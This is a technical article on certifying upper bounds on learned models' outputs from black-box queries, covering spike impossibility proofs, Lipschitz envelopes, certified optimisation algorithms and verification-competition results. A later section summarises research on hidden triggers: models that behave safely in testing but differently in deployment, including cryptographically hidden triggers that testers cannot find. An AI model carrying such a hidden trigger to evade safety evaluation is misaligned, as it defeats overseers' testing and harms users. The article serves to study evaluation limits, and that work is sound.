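# Certifying worst-case output bounds of learned models from black-box queries

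## Certifying a maximum from queries

Certifying the worst-case output of a learned model means proving that its output never exceeds some number on any allowed input. A learned model is a function f trained on data, such as a neural network that turns sensor readings into a steering angle or a patient's measurements into a risk score. The question is how large f(x) can get for x in the set X of allowed inputs, and how much of the answer someone can find without looking inside the model.

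Many people who rely on a model are in that position. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) describes a user who gets a model from a third party, played no part in training it, and has no particular reason to trust the supplier's account of it. Such a user can still make queries, each of which consists of submitting one input to the model and reading the output. Black-box access allows only queries, while white-box access allows reading the model's architecture and its weights (the numbers that training sets).

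If a model computes 3x − 1 for x between 0 and 1, anyone who can read that formula knows that the maximum is 2 without running the model. Someone with only black-box access who queries 0, 0.5 and 1 gets −1, 0.5 and 2, but cannot yet rule out an output of 50 at x = 0.7.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) counts a system as a black box even when its internals are available, if they are too complex to reason about. This would include a network with billions of published weights. For guarantees, it is better to define a black box by access, because only some bounds require the weights.

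### What a query proves

If the model returns 0.71 on some allowed input, the maximum of f over X is at least 0.71. That inference needs no assumption about how the model works, and later queries can only push the figure up. Nothing comparable works from above. A query reveals f at one point and, taken alone, puts no limit on f anywhere else, so a thousand outputs below 0.71 are compatible with an output of 50 at the next input. (If X is small enough to query in full, the difficulty goes away.)

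In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, an annual contest for software that checks properties of networks, each tool receives a network, a region of inputs and a property, such as an output staying below a given value. The tool must either prove the property or produce an input that violates it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that when two tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that answered "violated", and the organisers check that answer by running the network once on the input the tool supplied. No single run could confirm the answer "holds", and requiring tools to supply proofs of it remains a longer-term goal.

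Even a lower bound on the maximum is subject to rounding error. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that replaying the same input on different hardware could change the output enough to make a violation disappear. For 2026, the competition's organisers fixed a reference environment and required the input to lie exactly within the allowed region. An output that misses the violation threshold by no more than 0.0001 still earns full points, but it does not count as evidence against a tool that gave the opposite answer. A claim that the maximum is at least 0.71 therefore holds up to rounding on a given machine, which matters only when the bound is very tight.

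### Certificates and their assumptions

Proving an upper limit on f requires assumptions about f as well as queries. A certificate is a number U, together with an argument that f(x) ≤ U for every x in X if the stated assumptions hold. The algorithms in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) return the best input found so far and a bound on how far its output can fall below the true maximum. If that output is 0.85 and the bound is 0.07, then U is 0.92. The bound on the shortfall is the accuracy of the certificate, ε.

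A method is sound if its certificates are never wrong when its assumptions hold. A sound method can still be useless, such as one that always returns U = 1 for a model whose output is a probability. Taking the largest of 1,000 outputs and adding 0.1 gives a more informative number, but it is unsound because queries can miss a spike. A spike is a large output confined to a region so small that queries are likely to miss it, and it can easily exceed the largest observed output by more than 0.1.

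The usual assumption is some form of smoothness. If a model f has Lipschitz constant L, its outputs for two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. One query therefore bounds the output for all nearby inputs. If L = 3 and f(x) = 0.5, the output can change by at most 0.3 within distance 0.1 of x, so every input in that neighbourhood has an output between 0.2 and 0.8. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives the general form, f(x) ± L·d for all inputs within distance d. With enough queries, these neighbourhoods cover X, and the largest of their upper bounds is a certified upper bound for the whole set.

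A modulus of continuity generalizes the Lipschitz bound to a function ω(t) that limits how much the output can change between inputs at distance t. The Lipschitz case is ω(t) = Lt. With ω(t) = 2√t, inputs 0.01 apart can differ in output by 0.2, ten times what a Lipschitz constant of 2 would permit. The ratio of 2√t to t grows without limit as t shrinks, so a function that reaches this bound at arbitrarily small distances has no finite L. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that Rudolf Lipschitz's 1864 study of Fourier series used the broader condition |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ M|x − y|^α, now called a Hölder condition, which reduces to the Lipschitz case when α = 1.

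L or ω has to be supplied separately, because queries alone can only bound it from below. If two queries 0.1 apart have outputs 0.3 apart, for example, L must be at least 3, but further queries alone can't rule out a larger value. Bachoc and colleagues assume that the algorithm starts with a valid L, though they concede that the smallest valid value is "rarely known exactly in practical black-box problems".

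### Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees

If its assumptions are true, a deterministic guarantee holds for every input in X, with no chance of error. For example, U = 0.92 means that no input in X gives an output above 0.92. A probabilistic guarantee may cover most inputs instead of all of them, and it may also have a failure probability δ, the chance that the guarantee itself is wrong.

Suppose that 300 inputs drawn at random all give outputs below 0.9. One can then state, with δ = 0.05, that at most 1% of inputs give outputs of 0.9 or more, because if the share were larger, the chance of all 300 outputs falling below 0.9 would be less than 5% (0.99 to the power 300 is about 0.049). The outputs for the remaining 1% could be any size. The 1% figure also depends on the distribution from which the inputs were drawn, so it no longer applies if the model is later used on a different mix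 of inputs. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) raises the same objection to probabilistic techniques in general, that their assumptions about the input distribution may not hold in practice.

Huang and colleagues classify verification methods in a similar way, with a separate category for one-sided guarantees, which bound a quantity only from above or only from below. A certificate alone is one-sided, since it bounds the maximum only from above. The largest output found bounds it from below, and further queries can narrow the interval between the two.

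### Finding, estimating and certifying

Testing a model for high outputs can mean finding one, estimating how often they occur, or certifying that there are none. Suppose X holds a million inputs and f exceeds 0.9 on exactly four of them. Finding a high output means identifying any one of the four, and estimating the frequency means arriving at something near four in a million. A sound method will never certify that no output exceeds 0.9, because that is false here. Yet 10,000 random queries would miss all four inputs about 96% of the time, and the test would then record no output above 0.9.

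In the testing of autonomous vehicles and aircraft, finding is called falsification. Corso and colleagues survey falsification, the search for the most likely failure, and the estimation of failure probability, but leave proofs of safety to the separate field of formal verification. They note that proving the absence of failures from samples may require a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples. Engineers instead deem a system safe when adequate exploration finds no failure, or when the estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. These criteria may well be sensible engineering, but they do not produce a U.

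Finding failures and estimating their probability are overlapping tasks. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticizes falsification because it tends to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) treats estimation as the more general task, because estimating the failure probability well also finds individual failures, including the most likely one.

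Certifying a function's maximum can take far more queries than finding it. Bachoc and colleagues give the example of a constant function, where any single query finds the maximum. Certifying that maximum to accuracy ε takes on the order of (L/ε)^d queries for a function of d input variables with a known Lipschitz constant L, since only a fine grid of queries can rule out a hidden bump taller than ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 100 queries for two variables and ten billion for ten.

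The competition shows the risk of counting search results as proofs. One entrant, SobolBox, works from queries alone. It spreads test points evenly over the input region, uses optimisation to push the most extreme outputs further, and returns "holds" if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". In the 2025 results of Kaulen and colleagues, 1,122 of SobolBox's "holds" answers counted as correct under strict checking. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in judging violations, 382 of those answers became incorrect. For each of the six other tools, which analyse the network's internals, at most 19 did.

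Some of the 382 may have been right, because a tolerance can create a violation that the original problem lacks, as Ladner and colleagues point out. SobolBox's 2026 record is far better, with 204 correct "holds" answers and two incorrect results of any kind. But a good record depends on which networks the organisers chose. One of their benchmarks, SoundnessBench, contains only properties that fail, and its designers hid some of the violating inputs where standard searches miss them.

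### A nuclear store and a classifier

Bachoc and colleagues motivate their work with an example from nuclear safety. Engineers submit inputs to a function and read back one number, as they would with a black-box learned model, although this function is not learned. The number is k-effective, which *Quantifying uncertainties on excursion sets under a Gaussian random field prior* (2015) explains as the number of neutrons that a collision with one neutron produces. An uncontrolled chain reaction occurs at 1.0. Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2016) give the details in *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets*. The system is a storage facility, the inputs are the density of the fissile material and the thickness of the water, and the safety threshold is 0.92, deliberately below 1.0.

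A safety authority may require proof that k-effective stays below the threshold over a whole range of storage conditions, which calls for a certificate with U ≤ 0.92. If the highest value found is 0.89, an accuracy of ε = 0.03 is just enough. With ε = 0.05, U is 0.94, which is a valid bound but too loose to prove that k-effective stays below the threshold.

The choice of X matters as much. Only about 88% of the full two-input region is safe, so no valid certificate of 0.92 exists for the whole region. The practical problem is to identify a part of it for which a valid certificate exists. Azzimonti and colleagues attempt this with 15 runs of the simulator, followed by 60 more at points their algorithm selects. Their guarantee is probabilistic and depends on a statistical model of the function. They require the whole identified region to be safe with probability 0.95, which is stricter than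 requiring that probability for each point separately. In a one-dimensional example they give, a region that met the point-by-point requirement had only about a 0.87 probability of being safe throughout.

The other use is proving that a classifier is robust. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. It is robust at an input x if no small change to x alters its choice. Let g be the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the correct class. If the maximum of g over the ball of radius r around x is below zero, the classifier picks the correct class everywhere in the ball. A proof of robustness is therefore a certificate with U < 0 for g over this ball.

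Suppose the correct class scores 2.5 and its best rival 1.1, so g(x) = −1.4. If the scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in Euclidean distance, g has one of at most √2, so it cannot reach zero at any point closer to x than 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. Brau and colleagues build their tutorial around this calculation, which requires one run of the model and a known L. (They write ε for the radius of the ball.) They use the predicted class in place of the correct one, so they certify that the prediction is stable near x, whether or not it is correct.

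Random testing is a poor guide to robustness. Harmful changes to an input are easy to compute, but small ones rarely occur by chance, so a network can pass many random tests even though a deliberate search would quickly make it fail. Ashtiani and colleagues measure the difficulty by the number of queries needed. One query shows whether the model misclassifies x, but finding out whether some nearby input changes the answer may take many more.

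In their setting, moreover, a query returns only the chosen label, not the scores. Even if the scores vary smoothly, the label jumps at the boundary between two classes, so the function that the user can query has no Lipschitz constant unless the classifier gives the same answer everywhere.

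## Why queries alone are not enough

A certifier is a procedure that queries a model n times and then issues a number U as an upper bound on the model's output. For every certifier that assumes nothing about the model, there is a model for which the bound is almost certainly false. A short proof constructs that model explicitly.

### The spike argument

1. Run the certifier on the zero function, a model whose output is 0 for every input. The certifier makes its n queries, reads n zeros and issues a bound, say U = 0.1.
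2. Divide X into N cells, with N far larger than n. If the certifier picks its queries at random, each cell has some probability of receiving one. Since n queries reach at most n cells, these N probabilities add up to at most n, so at least one cell has a probability of n/N or less.
3. Build a second model with a spike in that cell. Its output is 0 everywhere else and climbs to 50 inside the cell.
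4. Run the certifier on the second model. Unless a query lands in the chosen cell, every answer is again 0 and the certifier again issues U = 0.1. The true maximum is 50.

With 1,000 queries and a million cells, the certifier issues a false bound with a probability of at least 99.9%. Using a million queries doesn't help, because an infinite X can be divided into a billion cells. The height is also arbitrary, so the same argument works with 5,000 in place of 50.

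An adaptive certifier, which chooses each query based on earlier answers, does no better. Until a query hits the spike, every answer is 0, so the certifier makes the same queries as it would on the zero function. It may also choose when to stop, but it must eventually stop on the zero function, so we can take n large enough that it nearly always stops within n queries. If U varies with the certifier's random choices, a tall enough spike exceeds nearly all the values U might take.

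Placing the spike doesn't require knowing how the certifier chooses its queries. A cell chosen at random works equally well, since any n queries reach that cell with probability at most n/N. Kunsch, Novak and Rudolf use the same technique in *Solvable Integration Problems and Optimal Sample Size Selection* (2018) to extend their impossibility results to randomised algorithms, and trace it to a 1959 paper by N. S. Bakhvalov.

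The same argument applies to any model f, not only the zero function. Adding a spike to f in a cell that the queries miss, as they probably will, produces a second model with the same answers and a higher maximum. The certifier can avoid this problem only by issuing a trivial bound, such as U = 1 for a probability. If f is continuous and the certifier queries forever, eventually coming arbitrarily close to every input, the largest output found approaches the maximum, but the certifier can never tell from the answers how large the remaining gap is. Stopping rules are limited for this reason, and Törn's course slides, *Global Optimization*, state that without further information about the problem, there is no way to judge the quality of a solution after a given number of evaluations.

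Widely used software can be fooled in the same way. *The Cost of Deterministic, Adaptive, Automatic Algorithms* (Clancy, Ding and colleagues, 2013) constructs a spiky function to defeat quad, MATLAB's routine for computing integrals from function values. Every value quad sampled was zero, so it returned an integral of 0, although the true value was about 0.3694 and the error tolerance was set to 10⁻¹⁴.

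### Smoothness of an unknown degree

Assuming continuity does not rule out a spike from 0 to 50, because the function can rise to 50 in a straight line and come down again. The spike can even be infinitely differentiable. Kunsch and colleagues place such bumps in one of N equal intervals to prove that no algorithm can estimate the integral of every infinitely differentiable function on [0, 1] to a given accuracy with high probability. Their bumps have to grow taller as they get narrower, since an integral depends on area. A maximum depends only on height, so a bump of fixed height can change it however narrow the bump is.

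Assuming only that the model has some finite Lipschitz constant L fails for the same reason. A tent of height 50 in a cell one millionth wide climbs 50 over half a millionth, so its Lipschitz constant is 100 million. That is finite, so the spiked model satisfies the assumption. The assumption is useful only if it includes a numerical bound on L. If L is known to be at most 3, for example, the tallest tent that fits into the same cell has a height of 0.0000015.

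A certifier cannot reliably determine L from the queries, because queries that miss a spike miss its slope as well as its height. Bachoc and colleagues remark that their lower bound suggests that certified algorithms cannot adapt to an unknown L. Their proof takes a function f whose smallest Lipschitz constant is below the assumed L, finds a region that the queries missed, and adds a bump there whose slope equals the difference. Both f plus the bump and f minus the bump agree with f at every query and satisfy the assumption, so a valid certificate has to allow for both. Even an algorithm designed for that particular f has to make enough queries to leave no room for such bumps. The larger L is, the narrower the bumps can be and the more queries it takes to exclude them, so no finite number of queries is enough for every possible L.

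### Checking every input

If X is finite, a certifier can query every input in it. If the model is also deterministic, the largest output observed is the exact maximum over X, and the certificate requires no smoothness assumption.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick out the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Their brute-force proof treats each model as a black box and runs it on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. They used it to measure accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but the same runs would also give the exact maximum of any output. The proof took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per model, and four integers was the longest sequence for which they found it feasible. A fifth integer would have raised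 the number of inputs to more than a billion.

Checking only part of a finite set saves few queries. If each of the N inputs is its own cell, then by the spike argument, at least one input has at most an n/N chance of being queried when the certifier makes n queries. A certifier that issues a non-trivial bound and fails with probability at most δ for every possible model must therefore query at least (1 − δ)N inputs, which is 95% of them for δ = 0.05.

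A language model has too many possible prompts to test them all. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens, a length of a sentence or two at most. Running them all at a billion queries a second would take about 3 × 10⁷⁷ years. Numerical inputs also have finitely many values on a computer, so testing them all is occasionally feasible. A single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a million queries a second would cover a one-input model in 72 minutes. At the same rate, a model with two such inputs would take more than 500,000 years.

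### Hidden triggers and average risk

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the safety testing of AI systems. The unsafe model's outputs match those of a safe model except on a set of inputs called triggers, which are rare in testing and common in use. This can happen without anyone planting the triggers. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was tested on few snowy roads but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip.

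The letters ε and δ have other meanings here. The probability that an input is a trigger is ε in testing and δ in deployment. A loss is a score from 0 to 1 for how bad an output is. G is the gap between the average loss on triggers and the average on other inputs (the paper calls it L, but it is not a Lipschitz constant). The tester wants to estimate the deployment risk, which is the average loss in deployment.

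A passive tester runs the model on m random test inputs. Srivastava proves that, for any method of estimating the risk, the expected error is at least (δG/4)(1 − ε)^m on at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe. When mε is at most 1/6, this bound is at least 5δG/24. Suppose that triggers make up one test input in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001) and half of the inputs in deployment (δ = 0.5), and that G = 1. After 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.11.

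The proof compares the test results for the two models. Each test input reveals a difference with probability at most ε, so all m results look the same for both models with probability at least (1 − ε)^m. The true risks differ by at least δG, so any estimate is off by at least δG/2 for one of the models. When the results look the same, the tester makes an error of at least this size half the time, which accounts for the factor of 1/4.

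The passive bound doesn't cover a tester who suspects that snow is a problem and chooses to test in snow. For adaptive testers, Srivastava scatters the triggers with a random hash function, which assigns each input a pseudorandom number and makes it a trigger if the number is below ε. Earlier answers then don't help the tester choose the next input, and m queries hit a trigger with probability at most mε. The worst-case expected error is at least (εG/4)(1 − mε), which is at least 7εG/32 when mε is at most 1/8.

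This bound is much weaker, about 0.00002 in the example above, because it contains ε where the passive bound has δ. The construction scatters triggers at random, so on average they are as rare in deployment as in testing. A further theorem restores the gap by assuming that certain cryptographic functions are hard to invert. In its construction, every input in deployment is a trigger, but a tester with realistic computing power and no secret key has a negligible chance of finding one.

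Srivastava also calculates how many queries detection takes. With independent random tests, the first trigger turns up after 1/ε queries on average, and ln(1/η)/ε queries are enough to find one with probability 1 − η. For ε = 0.001, that is 1,000 queries on average, 2,996 for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance. However, a tester has to know ε to use the formula, and ε is a property of the model that the queries were supposed to uncover.

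All of these error bounds concern average risk, which a rare failure hardly changes. Suppose that the hash function makes one input in a million a trigger, that the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, and that the tester makes 1,000 queries. The adaptive bound on the error in the average is then only about 0.00000025. Yet the tester has at least a 99.9% chance of missing every trigger, and if it then reports that the loss never exceeds 0, its estimate of the maximum is wrong by 1, the largest possible error. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly argues that a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because a safety claim has to rule those failures out.

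Srivastava contrasts the black-box limits with white-box probing, in which a classifier uses the model's internals to predict whether an input is a trigger. The probe's quality γ is its accuracy on triggers plus its accuracy on other inputs, minus 1. Srivastava states that 18 ln(12/η)/(γ²t²) samples from deployment, and the same number from testing, are enough to estimate the risk to within t with failure probability η. For γ = 0.8 and t = η = 0.05, that is about 62,000 samples from each.

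The comparison is uneven because the probing tester gets samples from deployment and the black-box testers do not. Anyone with such samples can submit them as ordinary queries and average the losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper's proof also uses, 738 queries would achieve the same accuracy without a probe. The proof also contains a mistake in the step that corrects for the probe's errors. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, triggers make up 10% of inputs, and the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. The corrected estimate of the loss on triggers then averages 0.56 instead of 1, however many samples the tester collects. The result is therefore poor evidence for the value of reading the weights, and it concerns an average, not a maximum.

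Srivastava states the limits of the lower bounds. The bounds hold for purpose-built worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. They also assume that the unsafe model matches the safe one perfectly outside the trigger set. It is still unknown whether any testing method can match the bounds.

### "Trained models are not adversarial"

That first limit suggests the objection that the impossibility proof may be about functions that never occur. Nobody trains a model to return 0 except in one cell out of a million, and ordinary training is not designed to defeat a certifier.

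Many models may well have no tall, narrow spikes, but the queries can't establish this, because a model with spikes between the queried inputs would have given the same answers. A certificate that relies on the absence of such spikes has to list it as an assumption, preferably with numbers. Suppose that inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that any output above 0.9 belongs to an unbroken stretch of such outputs at least 0.01 wide. Then 200 evenly spaced queries that all return less than 0.9 prove the bound U = 0.9. Without that minimum width, they prove nothing about the inputs between them.

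Some models also come from suppliers with something to hide, who can plant a spike on purpose. A function can also defeat a numerical method even when nobody intends it. Clancy and colleagues quote the numerical analyst James Lyness, who warned that automatic integration routines are likely to be unreliable on perhaps 1 to 5% of problems, and that there is no straightforward way to predict which apparently reasonable problems will go wrong. To illustrate the warning, Clancy and colleagues designed a function that makes quad fail in a different way from the spike. The routine stops when two estimates of the integral agree. They built the function so that the two estimates agree exactly, and quad returned 0.1733 when the correct answer was 0.1925.

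Clancy and colleagues accept that such routines can fail, since any method that works from function values can, but they object that no theory tells the user what was wrong with the function when this happens. Their own algorithms come with a condition that rules out the spikes. *Local Adaption for Approximation and Minimization of Univariate Functions* (2016) describes a later routine of this sort, guaranteed only for functions whose second derivatives do not change drastically over a small interval.

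A user who starts the routine with n points in effect assumes that nothing important is much narrower than about 1/n of the interval. With 100 starting points, that limit is about a hundredth of the interval.

Clancy and colleagues also measured what happens when such a condition fails. One of their algorithms approximates a function to within a set tolerance, which would also bound its maximum. It assumes a limit τ on how sharply the function bends relative to how steep it gets, and 1/τ is roughly the width of the narrowest spike allowed. They ran it on randomly generated bumps, many of them very narrow. The answer was correct whenever a bump met the condition and the algorithm stayed within its query budget. But when τ started at 10, only 26% of the bumps met the condition, even though the algorithm raises τ when the data contradict it. The algorithm returned a wrong answer without warning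 on 74% of the bumps. Starting at τ = 1,000 cut these silent failures to 12% but required more queries.

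## Certificates from a known smoothness bound

If a user knows how fast a model's output can change, every query limits the output at every other input. Suppose that the supplier proves, or someone with access to the weights calculates, that ω is a modulus of continuity for f. When the model returns f(x₁) at x₁, its output at another input x is at most f(x₁) + ω(t), where t is the distance between x and x₁. After n queries there are n such limits on f(x). All of them hold, so the lowest one does too:

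U(x) = min over i = 1, …, n of [f(xᵢ) + ω(distance from x to xᵢ)]

This function is the envelope, and its maximum over X is a certificate. The nearest query often sets the limit at a given x, but a more distant query with a very low output can set it instead.

No sound method can certify a smaller upper bound from the same answers and the same ω, because the model might be identical to the envelope. Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*, call the envelope the best upper bound that the available information allows. In the Lipschitz case, the envelope passes through every observed output and never changes faster than L allows, so a model equal to it would have given the same answers, and its maximum would be exactly the certified number. The same holds for any ω with ω(s + t) ≤ ω(s) + ω(t), such as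 √t.

A cruder bound avoids computing the envelope's maximum, which can be hard. Let M be the largest output found and r the covering radius, so that every allowed input is within distance r of a query. Then no output exceeds M + ω(r). This bound is never lower than the envelope's maximum, because it replaces every queried output with M.

### The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm

In 1972, S. A. Piyavskii and Bruno Shubert published papers with the same rule for choosing queries: query the input where the envelope is highest. The envelope's height at that input is the certified bound, so lowering the bound requires lowering the envelope there.

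For example, a model with one input x between 0 and 1 might have L = 2, f(0) = 0.3 and f(1) = 0.5. The first value implies that f(x) ≤ 0.3 + 2x, and the second that f(x) ≤ 0.5 + 2(1 − x). The two lines cross at x = 0.55, where both equal 1.4, so U = 1.4. (The cruder bound gives 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5.) The algorithm therefore queries x = 0.55. If the model returns 0.4, two peaks of height 0.9, at x = 0.3 and x = 0.8, replace the peak at x = 0.55, so U falls to 0.9.

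With one input variable, if the envelope has a peak of height H between two queries and the model returns v there, two peaks of height (H + v)/2 replace it, so lower outputs bring the certificate down faster. Here the new peaks have height (1.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.9. If the next two queries, at 0.3 and 0.8, return 0.35 and 0.45, the remaining peaks have heights 0.625 and 0.675. After five queries, U is therefore 0.675, and the largest output found is still 0.5.

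The envelope also shows where the maximum cannot be. After the first three queries, it lies below 0.5 for x under 0.1 and for x between 0.5 and 0.6. Since the model has already returned 0.5, this fifth of the interval needs no more queries. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (Malherbe and Vayatis, 2017) uses this observation in an algorithm called LIPO, which draws inputs at random and queries only those where the envelope is at least as high as the largest output found. The paper proves that these are exactly the inputs where some function consistent with L and the answers so far could have its maximum.

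*Progressive global random search of continuous functions* (Devroye, 1978) reports that Shubert found his method needs far fewer evaluations than an evenly spaced grid when there is one input variable. With more variables, finding the envelope's highest point becomes hard. Bouttier and colleagues relate this problem to computing a Voronoi diagram, which divides space according to the nearest query and takes exponentially more computation as the number of variables grows. The algorithm therefore suits models with few inputs, or models so slow to run that the extra computation hardly matters.

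### Certified DOO

DOO stands for deterministic optimistic optimization. Bachoc and colleagues add certificates to this older algorithm, which replaces the envelope with a staircase that is looser but much easier to maximise. It works on cells, such as intervals or cubes:

1. Start with one cell that contains all of X and query its centre. Give the cell a score of f(centre) + Lw, where w is its width. No input in the cell is further than w from the centre, so no output in the cell exceeds the score.
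2. Select the cell with the highest score among those not yet split. Its score is the certificate U. Stop if U exceeds the largest output found by at most ε.
3. Otherwise, split the selected cell into K smaller cells, query the centre of each, compute their scores and go back to step 2.

The unsplit cells always cover X, so one of them contains the input with the highest output. That cell's score is at least the maximum of f, and the selected cell's score is at least as high.

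Suppose L = 2 on the interval from 0 to 1, and the model returns 0.4 at x = 0.5. The whole interval then scores 0.4 + 2 = 2.4. The algorithm splits it in half, and the model returns 0.35 at 0.25 and 0.45 at 0.75. The halves score 1.35 and 1.45, so U = 1.45 and the algorithm splits the right half next. If the model returns 0.42 and 0.48 for the two resulting quarters, they score 0.92 and 0.98. The left half, which the algorithm has not yet split, now has the highest score, so U = 1.35.

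That is about twice what the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm certified after five queries. Using w/2 in the scores would easily remove part of the difference, because no input is further than half a width from the centre of its interval. The same five queries would then give U = 0.85. Certified DOO's advantage is its computing time, which, apart from the queries, is proportional to about n log n. Bachoc and colleagues expect the running time of Piyavskii–Shubert to grow like n raised to a power proportional to the number of variables.

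### The cost of more input variables

Suppose each input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and L = 1 in the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two inputs as their largest difference in any coordinate. To certify M + 0.1, the queries need a covering radius of 0.1. With one variable, five queries at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 achieve this. With d variables, a grid of all combinations of these values takes 5^d queries. If ω(t) = √t instead, the covering radius has to be 0.01, since √0.01 = 0.1, so each variable needs 50 values.

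| Input variables | Queries for ω(t) = t | Queries for ω(t) = √t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 784 | about 10⁵⁴⁸ | about 10¹³³² |

The last row is the size of a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. At a million queries a second, the model with ten variables takes ten seconds in the Lipschitz case and about 3,100 years in the other. (The earlier figure of ten billion queries for ten variables ignores constant factors. A query covers inputs on both sides of it, which saves a factor of 2 per variable.)

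Any arrangement of the queries needs at least 5^d of them, because each query covers a cube with sides of 0.2 and it takes at least that many such cubes to fill the unit cube. The same comparison of volumes shows that for images with 784 dimensions, a realistic budget of a million queries cannot bring the covering radius below 0.491, only slightly less than the 0.5 achieved by a single query at the centre of the cube.

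Placing the queries at random gives a weaker guarantee. With L = 2 and one variable, 30 evenly spaced queries certify an upper bound of M + 0.033. For 30 random queries, the bound of Malherbe and Vayatis is M + 0.2, and it holds only with probability 95%.

A value of L is meaningful only for a specified norm. Changing every pixel of the small image by 0.1 moves it by 0.1 in the maximum norm but by 2.8 in Euclidean distance. A model with a Euclidean constant of 1 may therefore have a constant as large as 28 in the maximum norm, and the grid would then need 140 values per pixel instead of 5.

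The size of X matters as much as the number of variables. If X contains only the images within 0.1 of a given image in the maximum norm, a single query at that image certifies an upper bound of its output plus 0.1, however many pixels there are. This is why we can use a known L to prove that a classifier is robust near one input. For an image with 784 pixels, tightening the gap to 0.05 by queries alone would take 2⁷⁸⁴ queries, about 10²³⁶.

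For a Hölder condition, ω(t) = Ct^α, the covering radius must be (ε/C)^(1/α). Halving ε then multiplies the number of grid points by 2^(d/α). For d = 10, this factor is 1,024 when α = 1 and about a million when α = 1/2.

The envelope works the same way for any modulus. With ω(t) = √t and the earlier answers of 0.3 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1, the two limits meet at x = 0.64, and U = 1.1. This is lower than the 1.4 for L = 2 because √t is smaller than 2t at distances above 0.25. At shorter distances √t is larger, so further queries help less, and an answer of 0.4 at x = 0.64 lowers U only to 0.91. *Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert Algorithm and Its Variants* (2021) generalises the 1972 algorithm to functions whose gradient is Lipschitz and to a broader class.

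For a fixed L, Malherbe and Vayatis prove that no algorithm can make the worst-case gap between the true maximum and the largest output found shrink faster than n^(−1/d). They point out that the functions behind this result are flat except for a narrow spike, and are of little practical interest. This is a fair objection when searching for a maximum, but a certificate must allow for any spike that the smoothness assumption permits.

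Settling for a quantile of the outputs instead of the maximum helps only a little. For functions of d > 1 variables, *Deterministic computation of quantiles in a Lipschitz framework* (2024) gives algorithms whose error shrinks like N^(−1/(d−1)) after N evaluations, and proves that no algorithm improves on this rate. With ten variables, a tenfold gain in accuracy takes about a billion times as many queries for a quantile and ten billion times as many for the maximum.

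Recent methods have the same limit. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization*, track the inputs where the maximum could still be and describe their basic algorithm as intractable above 15 variables. A variant for more than 50 variables searches only small "trust regions" around promising inputs, so each of its certificates bounds the maximum within a region and not over X.

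Replacing the Lipschitz constant with a statistical model of f doesn't remove the problem either. In *Prequential E-Values for Selected-GP Near-Optimality Certificates*, Tavory and Cohen (2026) use Gaussian processes, which predict f between the queries and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. They find that with tens or hundreds of evaluations, bounds over the whole domain become weak when f has more than a few variables, and that the valid result is then often no certificate.

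### The optimal number of queries

A grid spends as many queries where f is low as where it is high, which is wasteful. Suppose that f(x) lies Δ below the maximum. A query at x keeps the envelope within ε of the maximum at every input up to a distance of (Δ + ε)/L, so where outputs are low, one query takes care of a large neighbourhood. Its volume is roughly ((Δ + ε)/L)^d. The number of queries needed per unit of volume is the reciprocal of that, and adding it up over X gives

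L^d ∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)^d.

Bachoc and colleagues prove that this integral determines the optimal number of queries, up to constants that depend on d, L and X and a factor logarithmic in 1/ε. Certified DOO achieves this rate without knowing f in advance. In 1991, Pierre Hansen, Brigitte Jaumard and S.-H. Lu derived the upper bound for one variable and wrote that extending it to more variables "appears to be difficult".

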